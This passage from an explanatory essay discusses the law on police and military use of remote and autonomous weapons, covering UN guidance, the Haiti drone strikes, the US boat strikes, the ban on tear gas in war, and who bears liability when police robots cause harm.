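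The guidance also warns that policing puts "special constraints" on remote force, because officers at a distance have less chance to assess a situation and end it peacefully. Police should authorise a remote, automatic or autonomous weapon only if they can ensure its normal use will be lawful, and someone independent of the manufacturer should test it first. The guidance calls for "an appropriate measure of human control" but doesn't specify how much control is appropriate.

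That passage draws on a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, also by Heyns. He had seen companies start to sell machines like the Skunk, a South African drone for controlling crowds. He argued that governments have a closer duty to the people they police than to enemies in war. Before using force, police have to consider each person's circumstances and intentions, which is difficult from a distance.

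Heyns thought unmanned systems generally couldn't capture anyone. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* quotes him as saying that they "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people. This objection is weaker when officers are nearby, as in Sacramento, where a drone took away a man's knife and deputies then arrested him. It is stronger against a drone that flies miles from any officer and carries only explosives.

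Heyns also argued in his report that better technology places heavier obligations on police. If a robot gives them more time and a recording of what happened, they should have to decide more carefully and explain themselves more fully. This is probably the best answer to Joh's puzzle, because it treats the operator's safety as a reason to expect more of the operator. Heyns also asked whether unmanned weapons, especially autonomous ones, could ever be lawful in policing, but he left that question open.

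### When the rules of war apply

Joh's puzzle mostly doesn't arise in war, where a drone operator thousands of miles away may lawfully kill a sleeping enemy soldier. A great deal therefore depends on which body of law applies.

| | Policing | Fighting in an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be killed | Someone who poses an imminent threat to life, if nothing less will work | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting |
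| Effect of the operator's safety | Removes a common reason for force | None |
| What proportionality compares | Harm to the suspect and the threat he poses | Expected harm to civilians and the military advantage |
| Capture | Police must try it if they can | Soldiers must accept surrender but usually needn't seek it |
| Warning | Before shooting, if possible | Before attacks that may affect civilians, if circumstances permit |
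| Tear gas | Allowed, with limits | Banned as a method of warfare |

A government can't choose the more permissive rules just by announcing a war. Outside wars between countries, an armed conflict normally requires prolonged and intense violence involving an organised armed group. Riots and ordinary crime don't qualify, even if they kill many people.

Haiti's government hasn't set out a clear public legal argument for its drone strikes, but it could make a serious one. The gangs hold most of the capital, have military rifles, and have joined forces in a coalition called Viv Ansanm. If that coalition is organised enough, the fighting may legally count as an armed conflict, and the government could then lawfully attack the coalition's fighters without waiting for them to threaten someone.

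JURIST reports that Human Rights Watch treats the gangs as criminals and the strikes as extrajudicial killings, which international human rights law forbids. Amnesty International calls them "probable extrajudicial executions". The UN Security Council has told the international force that supports Haiti's police to comply strictly with human rights law. That instruction doesn't settle whether there is an armed conflict, because human rights law also applies during one.

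The gangs control territory, so it is reasonable to argue that there is an armed conflict. But even then, the rules of war would justify only some of the strikes. A gang leader who directs the fighting might be a lawful target, but someone who only lives in his neighbourhood or pays him would not be. Even an attack on such a leader could be unlawful if he was about to give presents to children and the pilots should have expected to kill several of them.

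### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the US military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. President Donald Trump said the strike killed 11 people. The military then attacked more boats there and in the eastern Pacific, and had killed over 100 people by the end of the year.

The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and called the smugglers "unlawful combatants". It argued that the cartels were organised, armed and violent, and that their drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. On this view, the military could attack a boat's crew much as it would attack enemy soldiers, even if nobody on board was about to shoot.

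Critics replied that selling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack, however many users die. The US Coast Guard had long stopped such boats and arrested their crews. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said the strikes violated human rights law and called on the United States to halt them.

The critics have the better argument. The cartels are violent, but the administration did not show that they were engaged in anything like the prolonged armed violence against the United States that the usual test requires. If deaths from an illegal product were enough, a government could claim wartime powers against almost any large drug gang.

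The operators' safety also came up in a dispute about Congress's powers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The administration argued that the strikes weren't hostilities, largely because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews couldn't endanger Americans. The Obama administration had made a similar argument about bombing Libya in 2011.

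The Trump administration claimed a wartime power to kill, but cited the safety of its own forces to avoid a wartime limit on the president. This wasn't strictly a contradiction, because the word "hostilities" can mean different things in different laws. In police law, by contrast, an operator's safety should make force harder to justify.

One attack would be hard to defend even in a real war. After the first strike on September 2, two men survived in the wreckage, and the military killed them with another strike. The laws of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and the Pentagon's manual uses firing on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. The White House said the admiral in charge had acted lawfully.

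Members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton thought the men were trying to turn the boat back over and carry on. Representative Jim Himes saw two people in clear distress on a wrecked boat that couldn't move. If Himes was right, the law protected them from attack. A commander who can't tell from a video whether survivors are still fighting has a strong reason to wait, especially when the survivors can't reach any of the commander's forces.

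### Why police may use tear gas and soldiers may not

A government that chooses to fight under the rules of war loses an option that police have, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, as a method of warfare. If Haiti's government says it is at war with the gangs, its forces may kill gang fighters with explosives but may not use tear gas to drive them out of a building during the fighting.

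Tear gas is usually less harmful than a bomb, but it is banned in war mainly because it could lead to escalation. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas can't tell at once whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and their side might reply with something deadlier. In the First World War, armies tried irritant gases before they turned to chlorine. Police face less of this risk because their opponents can rarely answer with chemical weapons. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than one that depends on which gas was in the shell.

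Armies can also use tear gas to make killing easier. American forces in Vietnam used it to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where soldiers could shoot them. Small drones have made this tactic cheap. Ukraine has accused Russia of dropping tear-gas grenades from drones to force soldiers out of their trenches, and the organisation that oversees the convention has found the tear gas CS in samples from the front line.

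The ban may sometimes prevent soldiers from using gas to clear a building without killing everyone inside. The United States has long claimed the right to use riot-control agents in a few defensive situations, such as rescuing a pilot. But it would be hard to allow the humane uses without also allowing the Vietnam tactic, so a simple ban is probably safer.

The exception for police doesn't make every use of gas lawful. Heyns warned that tear gas can kill when it builds up in a confined space, and said police need detailed rules, such as a ban on firing tear-gas grenades into closed spaces. Yet American police have mostly used gas-firing robots against people barricaded indoors. That can be reasonable if the alternative is a gunfight, but only if the person has a way out and police let him use it.

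### Who is responsible

Common Dreams reported that Heyns worried responsibility for mistakes would become less clear when officers are less personally involved in using force. Even when investigators know who gave the command, it can be hard to decide how much that person is to blame.

Under the UN guidance, every officer, including a commander who orders force, is responsible for his own decisions. An operator can't excuse a clearly illegal act by saying that he followed orders, and the police may not punish him for refusing. Governments also have to regulate private security companies, which matters in Haiti, where contractors help to run the drone campaign. An independent authority should investigate any death or injury from a less-lethal weapon, even if the police think the force was lawful.

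In the United States, the injured person or their family can sue the officers for violating the Constitution. Officers often avoid liability through qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a "clearly established" right. In practice, courts often look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. A previous case had established that police couldn't do this to someone lying down, but the court decided that the two situations weren't similar enough.

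Robots will produce many situations that no court has considered. Judges can also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, in which case the next victim has no precedent either. The Supreme Court has said that some violations are obvious enough to need no earlier case. That might help someone police blew up after he had clearly surrendered, but probably not someone an operator shocked because the video lagged.

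It may be easier to sue the city, because cities can't claim qualified immunity. The victim still has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, or that an official with the power to make policy chose the unlawful act. A city that adopts a bad written rule on armed robots therefore takes on more legal risk than one whose officers improvise, which gives cities a reason to write rules carefully or to avoid writing them at all.

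The manufacturer might be responsible too. Isaacs and colleagues divide the possible harms by their cause:

| What happened | Who should usually pay |
|---|---|
| Police gave a harmful order and the robot obeyed | The police, and perhaps the maker if it should have foreseen the misuse and added a lock |
| Police gave a proper order and the robot malfunctioned | The maker, unless police used the robot for something it wasn't built to do |
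| The robot did its task in a harmful way that nobody expected | Perhaps both |

If courts followed this scheme in a case like Lubbock, they would first have to find out whether the operator saw the man under the robot. If the operator saw him and drove on without good reason, the police would be responsible. If the video froze and the robot kept moving, the maker might be responsible.

Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that police should bear more liability as their robots become more autonomous. This is the opposite of the usual proposal for self-driving cars, where responsibility moves from the driver to the company as the software takes over. They reason that software may already be better than people at judging where objects are, but nobody has shown that it is better at judging whether someone is dangerous. If police could avoid liability by letting software decide, they would have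 a reason to use it too soon.

An operator may also take the blame for failures that he couldn't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her properly, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a video on a phone, so the charge had some basis, but Uber had relied on someone to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

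A police operator could end up in the same position. Suppose a supervisor gives him three armed drones to watch. One labels a phone as a gun, and he approves a shock two seconds later. He made the last mistake, and his name is on the record. But the maker designed a misleading label, and the supervisor gave him too much to watch. An investigation that looked only at his final command would repeat the error that the Supreme Court corrected in *Barnes*.

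Without adequate records, a maker can blame the operator, the operator can blame the picture he was shown, and a court may be unable to tell who is right. To avoid this, the robot would have to record what the operator saw and when, every label the software showed, and every command he gave. The department would have to keep its staffing orders and training records, and an independent investigator would need access to all of it.

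Even with good records, victims can't recover their hospital bills from officers who are immune. Isaacs and colleagues therefore propose a compensation fund, modelled on the American scheme for people injured by vaccines. Robot makers and police departments would pay into it, and injured people could claim without overcoming qualified immunity. Regulators could charge more for products that caused more injuries or lacked safety features. Police would still need to face discipline or prosecution for deliberate abuse, since a department might otherwise treat the payments as an ordinary cost of using robots.
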